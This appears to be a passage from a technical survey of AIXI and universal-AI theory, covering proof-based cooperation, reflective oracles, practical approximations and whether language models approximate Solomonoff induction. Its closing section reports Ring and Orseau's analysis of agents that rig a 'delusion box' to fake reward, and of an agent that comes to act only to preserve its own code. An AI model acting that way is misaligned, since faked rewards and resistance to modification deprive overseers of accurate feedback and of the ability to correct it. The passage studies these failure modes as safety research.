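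*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire et al., 2014) obtains cooperation through proofs. Each player is a program that can read the other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a system of logic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself.

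Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and S will be true. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem S is provable. Both FairBots therefore find the proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length.

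FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the logic is sound. It can also cooperate with programs unlike itself, and doesn't have to treat its own choice as evidence. But it needs to see the other player's code and prove things about it. AIXI-tl also searches for proofs, but only during set-up and only to show that candidate programs don't overstate their value, so it proves nothing about the other player.

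### The grain-of-truth problem

An agent that cannot read the other player's code has to learn to predict that player from experience. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that this is sure to work if the agent has a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives some weight, however small, to its actual environment, including the other players' policies. Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities. If all the players in a repeated game have a grain of truth, see each other's moves and respond optimally to their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do noticeably better by changing strategy alone.

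This condition is hard to meet. Suppose Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match while Ben wins if they differ. Each assumes that the other always shows heads or always shows tails. Ann therefore shows whatever Ben showed last, and Ben shows the opposite of what Ann showed last. Neither player considered the other's actual strategy possible. If Ben adds "Ann copies my last coin" to his list of possible strategies, his best response is to alternate heads and tails, which isn't on Ann's list. Every addition changes somebody's best response. To meet the condition, each player's list must already include the best response to the other player's list.

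AIXI's list contains every computable environment, but a world with another AIXI in it is not computable, so it is not on the list. Two AIXIs that interact are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other, and their play need not approach a Nash equilibrium.

AIXI-tl is computable, so some program can simulate a world that contains a copy of it. That program is a hypothesis about the world, and it keeps its weight because Hutter's construction rates the agent's candidate programs against every hypothesis, however long or slow. The simulating program may be fairly short, because AIXI-tl's own code is short.

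The truncated-hypothesis agent has no such advantage. A hypothesis that directly simulates a copy of this agent would have to perform the copy's whole computation, which takes at least 2^l times as long as the limit t allows, so the agent gives that hypothesis no weight. A faster hypothesis might produce the same percepts if the copy behaves simply, for example by always defecting, but such a hypothesis may not exist.

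Even for AIXI-tl, a grain of truth is much less useful than Kalai and Lehrer's result suggests, because their result is about players who respond optimally to their beliefs, while AIXI-tl follows whichever candidate has the highest claim. With l = 20, a candidate would need about a million times its time limit to simulate one cycle of an AIXI-tl opponent, so it has to find a provable shortcut or leave the hypothesis that it faces such an opponent out of its claim.

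In an extreme case described earlier, the environment rewards the agent for pressing whichever button a copy of AIXI-tl does not press. AIXI-tl never gets a reward there, even though the universal prior gives this environment some weight. AIXI would eventually learn to press the right button.

### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Each hypothesis ν now generates the whole history, including the actions, so the agent revises its weights after choosing an action as well as after seeing the result. If h is the history and a is the new action, hypothesis i has the weight

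$$w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}$$

where w_i on the right is its starting weight. Hypotheses that expected the action gain weight at the expense of those that did not.

This changes the result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, each player cooperates 90% of the time, and under the second, each cooperates 10% of the time. AIXI gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating whatever it does, so it values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2. For joint AIXI, cooperating raises the first hypothesis's weight to 0.9, and the chance that the other player cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cooperating is then worth 1.64. If joint AIXI defects, the other player has a 0.82 chance of defecting too, so defecting is worth 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 3 = 1.36.

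But joint AIXI doesn't have a grain of truth either, because it is incomputable and so no hypothesis on its list generates its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore asked what it would learn in the worst case, if an adversary chose the actions. They adapted a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before. The repeated bits are easy to predict, but for some incomputable sequences of this kind, the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to them does not converge to 1.

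They applied this to an environment in which the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. For some endless series of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the rewards it has seen falls towards zero. AIXI's own prior avoids this problem because it contains the hypothesis "reward equals action" with a fixed weight, and the probability it gives to the correct rewards can never fall below that weight. Joint AIXI's model therefore does not dominate AIXI's prior, meaning that no constant factor limits how much worse the joint model's predictions can be. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's prior does not dominate joint AIXI's model either.

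They also prove a positive result for an agent that rescales the universal prior's probabilities, which can add up to less than one, so that they add up to one for each next symbol. This agent learns every deterministic computable environment that never stops sending percepts. The probability it gives to the correct percept approaches 1, even if an adversary picks the actions. So in the example with the repeated bits, the predictor was leaving too much probability for the sequence to end, and rescaling removes that probability. Nobody has shown that the same works for environments with randomness, and the theorem does not establish how quickly the agent learns.

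The negative theorems are weaker evidence against joint AIXI than they may seem, because a real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the harmful series. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. With or without rescaling, joint AIXI needs at least as much computing power as Solomonoff induction, plus an unlimited search through possible plans.

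### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Another way to get a grain of truth is to enlarge the list of hypotheses until it contains the agent. Giving every hypothesis a halting oracle doesn't work, because an agent that reasons about machines with that oracle needs a stronger oracle, and so on without end. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this regress by defining an oracle that answers questions about machines that use the same oracle.

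Given a machine T and a probability q, a reflective oracle answers "yes" if T outputs 1 with a probability greater than q and "no" if the probability is smaller. If the probability equals q, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent the kind of contradiction that Turing used. Suppose that T queries the oracle about whether T will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, T outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the only case where a random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle is consistent in this way for all machines at once.

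The same random answers let players reason about each other. In Ann and Ben's coin game, Ben would respond to any definite prediction of Ann's choice in a way that makes her change her choice. If each player can ask a reflective oracle about the other's program, the only consistent outcome is that both show heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor then defined a reflective version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with a reflective oracle. The agent is itself such a machine, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain other agents like it. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published a general solution to the grain-of-truth problem based on this idea. They constructed a class of policies that includes every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. When players also have to learn the rules of the game, having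 a grain of truth is not enough to make them act optimally. For that case, the researchers proved that players who explore by Thompson sampling approach a Nash equilibrium.

They also showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary program can approximate reflective AIXI. No one has shown this for AIXI without allowing a margin of error. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach underappreciated but describe its main limitation as serious. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't need a faster computer or a better program, and it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself.

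Reflective oracles let an agent predict a copy of itself, but they don't change how the agent responds to the prediction. Reflective AIXI still treats its own action as independent of what its copy does. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

### Universes instead of environments

An agent can also be uncertain about its own behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own policy as well as its environment. It evaluates each possible next action on the assumption that it will afterwards act as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest value. This replaces AIXI's search through every possible plan with a search one step deep.

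Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under certain assumptions, including that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers possible. They didn't show how to meet that assumption, but later work did, using reflective oracles. Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it still can't learn anything about a copy of itself from its own choice.

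*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two sets of beliefs. Each hypothesis is a universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, as in joint AIXI. The universal prior then gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other. If a policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, two unrelated policies of that length take 20,000 bits, but two copies of one policy take only 10,000 bits plus a short instruction to reuse it. The agent therefore has a reason to expect similar agents from the start, without a special assumption of similarity.

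The paper proves that a prior with such links between agent and environment predicts at least as well, on average, as one that treats them as independent. The average is over universes drawn from the linked prior itself, so the result is close to a tautology and would not reassure someone who thinks real agents are mostly unalike.

If the agent has a grain of truth, its predictions of itself and others converge to the true probabilities. In repeated games, such agents come close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the other players are. This allows two copies of an agent to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But players can test only their beliefs about what actually happens. A player that always defects may never learn that the other player would have cooperated if it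 had cooperated too. Players converge to an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under further conditions.

The paper provides the grain of truth with a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions of the form "After this history, is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than p?" The probability comes from a universal mixture over machines that can consult the oracle, so the definition is circular, like a reflective oracle's, but the paper proves that a consistent solution exists. An agent can find the probability by repeatedly halving the range, and ten questions fix it to within about 0.001.

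A reflective oracle has to treat a machine that never produces an output as if it output 0 or 1, and it can split the probability between them arbitrarily, which distorts the preference for simple hypotheses. The new oracle avoids this distortion, but each machine that uses it must fix a limit on its queries before producing each bit, so its agents can plan only a set number of steps ahead. Each version of the new oracle also works for only one prior. A reflective oracle allows unlimited planning and lets agents with different priors interact. Neither design limits computing time, and the machines in both theories rely on an oracle that no ordinary program can reproduce exactly.

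Most of these repairs would not help Rob. They let an agent predict itself and its copies, but the agent still affects the world only through an output channel, and Omega wants to see a change in Rob's memory. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) goes much further. In its most extreme model, the agent is only a string of bits on the environment's tape. The environment does all the computing and can overwrite the agent at any time.

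The problem is then to find the string of a given length that would lead to the most reward if someone placed it there, much as Russell and Subramanian looked for the best program a machine can run. This model covers Omega's inspection, the heat from Rob's computer and the cosmic ray. It also accounts for the time the agent spends thinking, although choosing the best string still requires an incomputable average over environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

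## Do today's AI systems approximate AIXI?

Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, learn by predicting text, which resembles Solomonoff induction in some respects. There is much less evidence that they approximate AIXI, which also has to choose actions over a long lifetime. Both comparisons are easier to judge after looking at a program that researchers built to approximate AIXI.

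### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. The AIXI equation has two computationally demanding parts, the search through every possible future and the sum over every hypothesis. The paper's agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces each with a much faster method.

For planning, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. The agent repeats four steps until it runs out of time:

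1. It follows the tree of futures it has built so far, choosing promising actions and drawing each percept at random from its model of the environment.
2. When it reaches a future that is not in the tree, it adds it.
3. From there, it simulates random actions up to the horizon.
4. It adds up the simulated rewards and updates the average for every action along the path.

An action can be promising because it has done well so far or because the agent has rarely tried it. After history h, the search picks the action a with the highest

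$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average simulated reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where m is the number of cycles left before the horizon and each reward lies between α and β. T(h) counts the visits to this point in the tree, T(ha) counts how often the search has tried a there, and C sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose C is 1 and the search has tried action A 90 times, with an average scaled reward of 0.6, and action B 10 times, with an average of 0.4. A scores about 0.83 and B about 1.08, so the search tries B next. As the number of samples grows, the estimates converge to those of the full search. The agent can also stop at any moment and take the action that looks best so far.

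For prediction, the agent replaces the universal prior with context tree weighting, or CTW. It writes its history as a string of bits and assumes that the chance of the next bit depends only on the last few. A hypothesis is a tree that specifies which recent bits matter. One tree, for example, might use only the last bit if it is a 1 but the last two if it is a 0. For each such context, the agent counts how often a 1 or a 0 came next. After a zeros and b ones, it predicts a 1 with probability

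$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

so a context that led to three 1s and one 0 gives 0.7. This formula is called the Krichevsky-Trofimov, or KT, estimator.

The agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D, weighting each by 2 to the power of minus its description length, as AIXI does with programs. The tree in the example takes 5 bits to describe if D is 3, so its weight is 1/32. There are 458,330 possible trees if D is 5, but they share most of their parts, so the agent can update the whole average for each new bit by changing the counts at only six points. In general, the number of trees grows roughly as 2^(2^D), while the work per bit grows only in proportion to D.

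Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games. With enough experience, it played close to optimally in several of them, including noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker. The hardest was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could not see the whole maze. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable.

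*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), which describes the same agent, claims that the approximation can largely preserve AIXI's generality. The design is general in that nobody has to program the rules of a game into it, but the agent can learn far fewer patterns than AIXI. If each cycle takes 8 bits to record and D is 96, nothing that happened more than 12 cycles ago can affect its predictions. For example, AIXI would soon learn to predict the digits of π because a short program generates them, but MC-AIXI-CTW never would, because the last few digits do not determine the next.

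### Why implementations do not start from AIXI-tl

MC-AIXI-CTW is closer to Hutter's truncated-hypothesis agent than to AIXI-tl, because it restricts the hypotheses and does its own planning.

AIXI-tl was a poor starting point for a practical agent because it has to run each of its candidates separately. They are arbitrary programs, without the common structure that lets context trees share calculations. AIXI-tl also has to finish its search for proofs before its first action, and it finds no useful candidates if the limit on proof length is too low. MC-AIXI-CTW still works with less time or a smaller D, though it plays worse.

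Programmers are still developing the design. In *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, a message to a mailing list, Noah (2026) reported that his version ran 1.4 to 3 times as fast as an existing C++ version and 70 to 140 times as fast as a Python one. In 18 trials, it earned more reward than both in 5, less than both in 6, and an amount between the two in 7. Noah ran these tests himself on a single laptop processor, and they show that the software has become faster without playing better. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a practical algorithm that scales up remains elusive.

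### Moving the work from planning to prediction

MC-AIXI-CTW predicts what the environment will do and then searches for a good plan. Catt and colleagues' Self-AIXI needs much less search because it predicts its own later actions and considers only which action to take now. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

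*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts how much reward it will collect after each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Practical reinforcement learning often works this way, but every earlier agent proven optimal in general environments used a model of the environment.

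AIQI learns from its own past returns, the rewards it collected over a fixed number of cycles after each action. If a return covers three cycles, the agent cannot calculate the return for cycle 20 until it has seen the reward in cycle 22. Kim and Lee therefore have it use only every Nth cycle as an example, where N is at least the number of cycles a return covers. With N = 4, the agent predicts the return for cycle 21 from those for cycles 17, 13, 9 and so on, all of which it already knows. It rotates through four predictors so that it can make a prediction in every cycle. Each predictor is a weighted mixture of many rules for predicting returns, much as AIXI's predictor is a mixture of environments.

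As its predictions improve, the agent chooses better actions. This changes the returns it has to predict, so its predictors must adapt. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best still achievable, provided that each mixture includes the correct rule. They show how to meet this grain-of-truth condition with a reflective oracle. They also prove a similar result for Self-AIXI without some of the assumptions that Catt and colleagues needed.

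No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can meet this standard for margins below a quarter of the maximum value. AIQI can because it never stops exploring at random, but this makes it dangerous in an environment with traps. Suppose there are two actions, one of which leads into a trap, and the agent acts at random 1% of the time. Its random actions then give it a 0.5% chance of entering the trap each cycle, and a more than 99% chance over 1,000 cycles. As with BayesExp, entering the trap doesn't prevent the agent from meeting the standard of optimality.

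In Noah's tests, a version of AIQI that used context trees was 5 to 10 times as fast as his MC-AIXI-CTW. Genewein and colleagues conclude more broadly from Self-AIXI and AIQI that prediction could in principle do most of what AIXI does. This makes the comparison with language models more plausible, but those agents predict their own behaviour or rewards as they act, whereas a language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Even a perfect prediction of what a person would write next does not show which action would earn the most reward.

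### Why prediction resembles compression

A language model takes a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it to minimise its log loss on the tokens that actually came next. Standard coding methods can store a token in about as many bits as the model's log loss on it. If a model assigns three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, these methods can store them in about 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A model that predicts text well can therefore be used to compress it well.

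Solomonoff's predictor compresses almost as well as anything can. If an ℓ-bit program produces a sequence, the universal prior gives that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ), so the predictor's total log loss on it is at most ℓ bits.

Training can also teach a network to weigh hypotheses against each other. Suppose each training sequence comes from one of two coins, chosen at random. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. After one head, the first coin is four times as likely as the second, so the best estimate of the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two heads, it is about 0.76. A network that minimises its log loss over many such sequences must give these same probabilities. Its parameters are fixed after training, but its predictions adapt to each new sequence as if it were computing which coin was likely to have produced it.

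The same holds for any collection of sources. If sources ν appear in the training data with probabilities w_ν, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the mixture

$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

If the sources are all computable and the weight w_ν halves with each extra bit in the program for ν, this mixture is essentially Solomonoff's predictor. The network can therefore learn its preference for simple programs from the training data.

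### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to produce such training data directly. They generated random programs in a small language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. They then trained networks to predict the outputs. They tested three sizes of five kinds of network, including transformers (the design behind today's language models) and LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time). Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

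Larger networks generally predicted better, and all of them had more trouble with the outputs of longer programs. Their log loss was also lower than an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, but they didn't necessarily beat the predictor itself. The researchers calculated the bound from the length of the program that generated each sequence, after removing some redundant instructions. Solomonoff's predictor may do much better than this bound, because other programs can produce the same output and add to its probability.

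A separate experiment provides a more exact comparison. The researchers trained networks on sequences from random context trees, for which CTW is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer matched CTW, and the largest LSTM came close. This is good evidence that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses without being programmed to. But the hypotheses were context trees, a much smaller class than all programs.

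The transformers, trained on sequences of 256 symbols, also predicted poorly when the researchers extended the test sequences to 1,024. The LSTMs did better on the longer context-tree sequences. Solomonoff's predictor has no such limit, and its guarantee covers an endless sequence.

Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks learned patterns that transfer to new problems, but say they cannot guarantee that the networks imitate the universality of Solomonoff induction.

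They suggest that language models' ability to learn from a few examples in a prompt may be a sign of rough Solomonoff induction. Random programs rarely produce anything people care about, so training on books and computer code written by people makes language models much more useful for human tasks. But it also means that their training data does not follow the universal prior.

### Do language models prefer short programs?

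Ebtekar and colleagues argue that any successful learner must prefer some explanations to others before it sees the data. They imagine a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to predict the result for 0. Most people would guess 0. But 19¹⁶ functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible results for 0. A learner with no preference among the functions can do no better than chance.

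A learner cannot get its first preference among hypotheses from earlier problems, because learning from those problems also requires a preference. Ebtekar and colleagues think the only known general answer is to prefer short programs, with length measured relative to what the learner already knows. They consider it reasonable to describe modern AI systems as rough approximations of this ideal, but call the evidence preliminary.

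The argument shows that language models must have some preference, since they generalise far better than chance, but it doesn't show that their preference matches Solomonoff's. A model might favour functions that its particular kind of network can represent easily, and many of those may also happen to have short programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend towards simple functions even before training, which is compatible with either explanation.

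Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue that minimising log loss makes a model fit the probabilities in its training data, not weigh explanations by program length, and that more computing power improves the fit without changing what the model is fitting.

They also directly tested 26 versions of language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Each model had to predict the next digit in sequences from a set of 177,591 programs. They compared each model's log loss with that of the KT estimator, which simply counts how often each digit has appeared. If a mixture gives the KT estimator a weight of 10%, the mixture's log loss can exceed the estimator's by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, however long the sequence is.

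| Language models | Extra log loss compared with the counter after 24 digits |
|---|---|
| Best | 4.5 bits |
| Median | 36.5 bits |
| Worst | 128 bits |

None of the models stayed within 3.32 bits. Over 256 digits, the three closest to that limit leveled off at 7 to 13 bits, while others kept falling further behind.

The 3.32-bit limit assumes that the mixture gives the counter a weight of 10%, but it could reasonably give it less. A weight of about 1 in 128 would allow an excess of 7 bits, and a weight of about 1 in 8,000 would allow 13 bits. The models that kept falling further behind are stronger evidence against the resemblance, because a mixture that includes the counter can fall behind it by at most a fixed amount. But these models are small by current standards. Zenil and colleagues exclude the newest systems, including Fable and Astra, from their claim about purely statistical language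 models, because they think these systems also build and test explicit models.

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that log loss alone makes a predictor match the source of its training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues get universality by drawing that data from random programs. For language models, the open question is whether human text and the network's design together produce a similar bias toward simplicity. Zenil and colleagues' test suggests that in smaller models they often don't.

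### Choosing a fair comparison

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone tests it, while AIXI starts with no data. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that researchers should compare AIXI with a network's design and training method together. A trained model should be compared with a version of AIXI that has been given the same training data.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, points out that Solomonoff induction isn't a very natural model of training on a dataset. It predicts a single sequence, so the simplest way to give it a dataset is to join the examples together. But the order of the examples can then distort its predictions. Given a million emails in alphabetical order, for example, it would predict that the next one begins with a letter near the end of the alphabet, even though a new email could begin with anything.

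Young's alternative assigns starting weights to many Solomonoff priors and adjusts the weights after each complete example. As the dataset grows, the average extra error per example approaches zero. He also proves that every predictor of this kind is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction with some choice of universal machine. The objection therefore concerns how to apply the theory to training and does not rule out language models as approximations.

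### Small average errors and large rare ones

Even a network that comes very close to the ideal mixture on average can be far from it in particular cases. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose expected log loss on the training mixture is at most η bits above the minimum. Let w be the weight of a particular source in that mixture. The ideal predictor's total squared error on that source is at most a constant times log(1/w). For the approximate predictor, the bound is

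$$O\!\left(\log\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The second term can be very large for a rare source. Suppose one source always begins with a string that has a one-in-a-million probability under the whole mixture. An otherwise ideal predictor could give 50/50 odds for each of the 10,000 bits after that string. This would raise its expected log loss by at most 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 bits, which would be hard to notice in training. But on that source, each of these predictions adds a squared error of one half, for a total of 5,000.

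Li and Teng prove that the damage can be this bad for infinitely many computable sources, but that the extra error averaged over the training mixture is only on the order of η. If no source is more than C times as common in a test as in training, the average error is at most on the order of log C + Cη. A model can therefore do very well on tests that resemble its training data and still predict badly in unusual situations.

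This limits what benchmark scores can show about the approximation. It is also a reason to add training data for important but rare tasks, because giving a source more weight lowers its worst-case bound.

### AIXI as an upper limit

Genewein and colleagues use Legg and Hutter's measure as a scale of intelligence, with AIXI at the top. They place human-level AI at roughly the ability of a median person. They place superintelligence much higher and suggest that it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

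They acknowledge that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. AIXI's advantage appears only when the range of tasks is broad enough. Since nobody can calculate the score, nobody can use the scale to measure how close a given system is to the top.

Genewein and colleagues think current methods might reach superintelligence without hitting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. Training on internet text could produce an increasingly general predictor, and developers could add planning on top. But they say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and they acknowledge a significant gap between AIXI's theory and today's practice. They say current models still have clear weaknesses in learning continually, handling very long contexts and planning reliably. They also leave open whether the reinforcement learning that follows initial training teaches models to plan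 anything like AIXI does.

An upper limit on performance doesn't imply that systems become more like AIXI as they improve. Two systems can have the same average score while one is good at mathematics and the other at navigation. Only a system very close to the maximum must make decisions almost as good as AIXI's by AIXI's own standard, and even then it may choose different actions when several are about equally good.

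### Two claims about convergence

AIXI Labs says that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It accepts that this claim needs to be more rigorous, and it is unsure how closely the agents converge or how they get there. When asked about the group's plans, a member called language models the best approximation of AIXI known so far.

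The first commenter on the announcement found it plausible that researchers can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI. But the commenter saw little reason to believe that AI systems converge to something like AIXI as developers make them more capable with popular training methods.

The first claim is well supported. The limit-computable agent described earlier approaches the optimal value as its margin of error shrinks, and Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under suitable assumptions. Another commenter suggested rebuilding MC-AIXI with a language model to help it choose actions and describe rewards. AIXI Labs already calls roughly this idea MC-AIXI-LLM. If such a system worked well, it would be further evidence for the first claim only, because its designers would have built AIXI's structure into it.

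The second claim depends on what developers train. Most of the evidence about language models concerns prediction, which is only half of AIXI. Developers mostly use short tasks for reinforcement learning, and the commenter expects them to continue, whereas AIXI has a single lifetime with no resets. Longer tasks would make the setting more like AIXI's but would not ensure that training finds AIXI's solution.

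To test the second claim, researchers would need to compare several generations of systems that use the same training methods. For prediction, they could generate sequences from short programs in an unfamiliar language and compare each system's log loss with that of the best mixture they can calculate. They would have to include both rare and common programs, since Li and Teng's result shows that an average can hide very large errors. If the systems are approaching Solomonoff induction, their extra loss relative to the mixture should stop growing on long sequences and shrink with each generation.

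Testing how a system acts would be more informative. In the earlier two-action example, AIXI took the known reward of action A when one cycle was left. With two cycles left, it tried the uncertain action B first, because it could use what it learned in the second cycle. Researchers could place a trained system in many unfamiliar environments of this kind, where they can calculate the best policy, and let it run for a long time without resets. They would then measure how much less reward it earns than that policy would.

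If the loss keeps shrinking with each generation, including in environments unlike those in training, the second claim becomes more credible. If it shrinks only when someone attaches a separate planning program, the results support only the first claim. A system might also learn to predict almost perfectly and still choose A every time, even with hundreds of cycles left to benefit from trying B.

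## Which safety conclusions drawn from AIXI carry over to trained systems?

Nobody has shown that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve, so a safety result about AIXI needs further argument before it applies to them. The amount of argument needed depends on what the result claims. A single example can refute the claim that something cannot exist, even if nobody can build that example. A prediction about what an agent will do is harder to transfer, because it depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

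### High intelligence with almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Some opponents think that a sufficiently intelligent being would have to behave morally. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

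Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI. Any goal that someone can measure can be turned into a reward signal, and AIXI will pursue whatever signal it receives. AIXI-tl and the Gödel machine, which unlike AIXI are computable, will do the same. Armstrong then imagines an agent like AIXI that has to design a machine small enough to exist in our universe and able to pursue some goal G. The argument doesn't require the designer to be possible, only the machine it designs.

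This step assumes that the designer would succeed, but even an unlimited designer will fail if no efficient program with goal G fits into our universe. Armstrong replies that a sceptic has to believe that a human society that badly wanted to build such a program would fail, even with huge resources and a million years to try, and that no training or evolution could ever produce one. That is hard to believe, but AIXI adds nothing to this argument or to Armstrong's point that human motives already vary enormously, from those of saints to those of serial killers.

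AIXI is also an awkward example of an agent with an arbitrary goal because, strictly speaking, its final goal is always to maximize reward, whatever the reward is given for. If it were rewarded for making diamonds, it would make them only as long as that was the best way to get reward. Armstrong sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal in a footnote. One could instead define the goal in terms of the world itself, but Soares's diamond problem shows how hard that is.

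The conclusion still carries over in one respect. If intelligence means skill at achieving goals, AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence alone makes an agent moral, and a counterexample doesn't have to be buildable. But the existence of an agent with a given goal doesn't show how often training produces one. Learning from human text might make human-like goals much more likely without making the orthogonality thesis false. Armstrong says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents people could build, and that it matters to designers mainly as a warning not to rely on intelligence to supply good goals.

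### The delusion box

A more specific worry is that an agent will get its reward without doing the task. Ring and Orseau study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent and can alter every percept before it reaches the agent. The agent programs the box as part of each action. At first, the box passes every percept through unchanged.

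They consider four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in what they maximise:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, as AIXI does. It sets the box to report the highest possible reward in every cycle.
- The goal-seeking agent tries to observe evidence that it has achieved a particular goal, as soon as possible. It sets the box to produce that evidence.
- The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next percept correctly. It sets the box to produce something easy to predict.
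- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses as it can. It has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from percepts it has written itself.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, Ring and Orseau calculate how sure it has to be that the box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r̄ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent could earn honestly if there is a box. Using the box gives at least P per cycle. Leaving it alone gives at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better whenever

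$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will use the box once it is more than 67% sure, and one that earns 0.9 will use it once it is more than 91% sure. The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence because its utility halves with each cycle of delay. If the box can fake success in one cycle and real success takes ten, a probability above 1 in 512 is enough.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. An agent whose box already reports the maximum reward can lose reward only if something alters the agent. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. One condition is that the agent can still see the real world while it receives false rewards, because otherwise it could not watch for threats.

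Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one behaves as its designers intended, but that doesn't make it safe, because it would have no reason to protect people if it could learn more by harming them.

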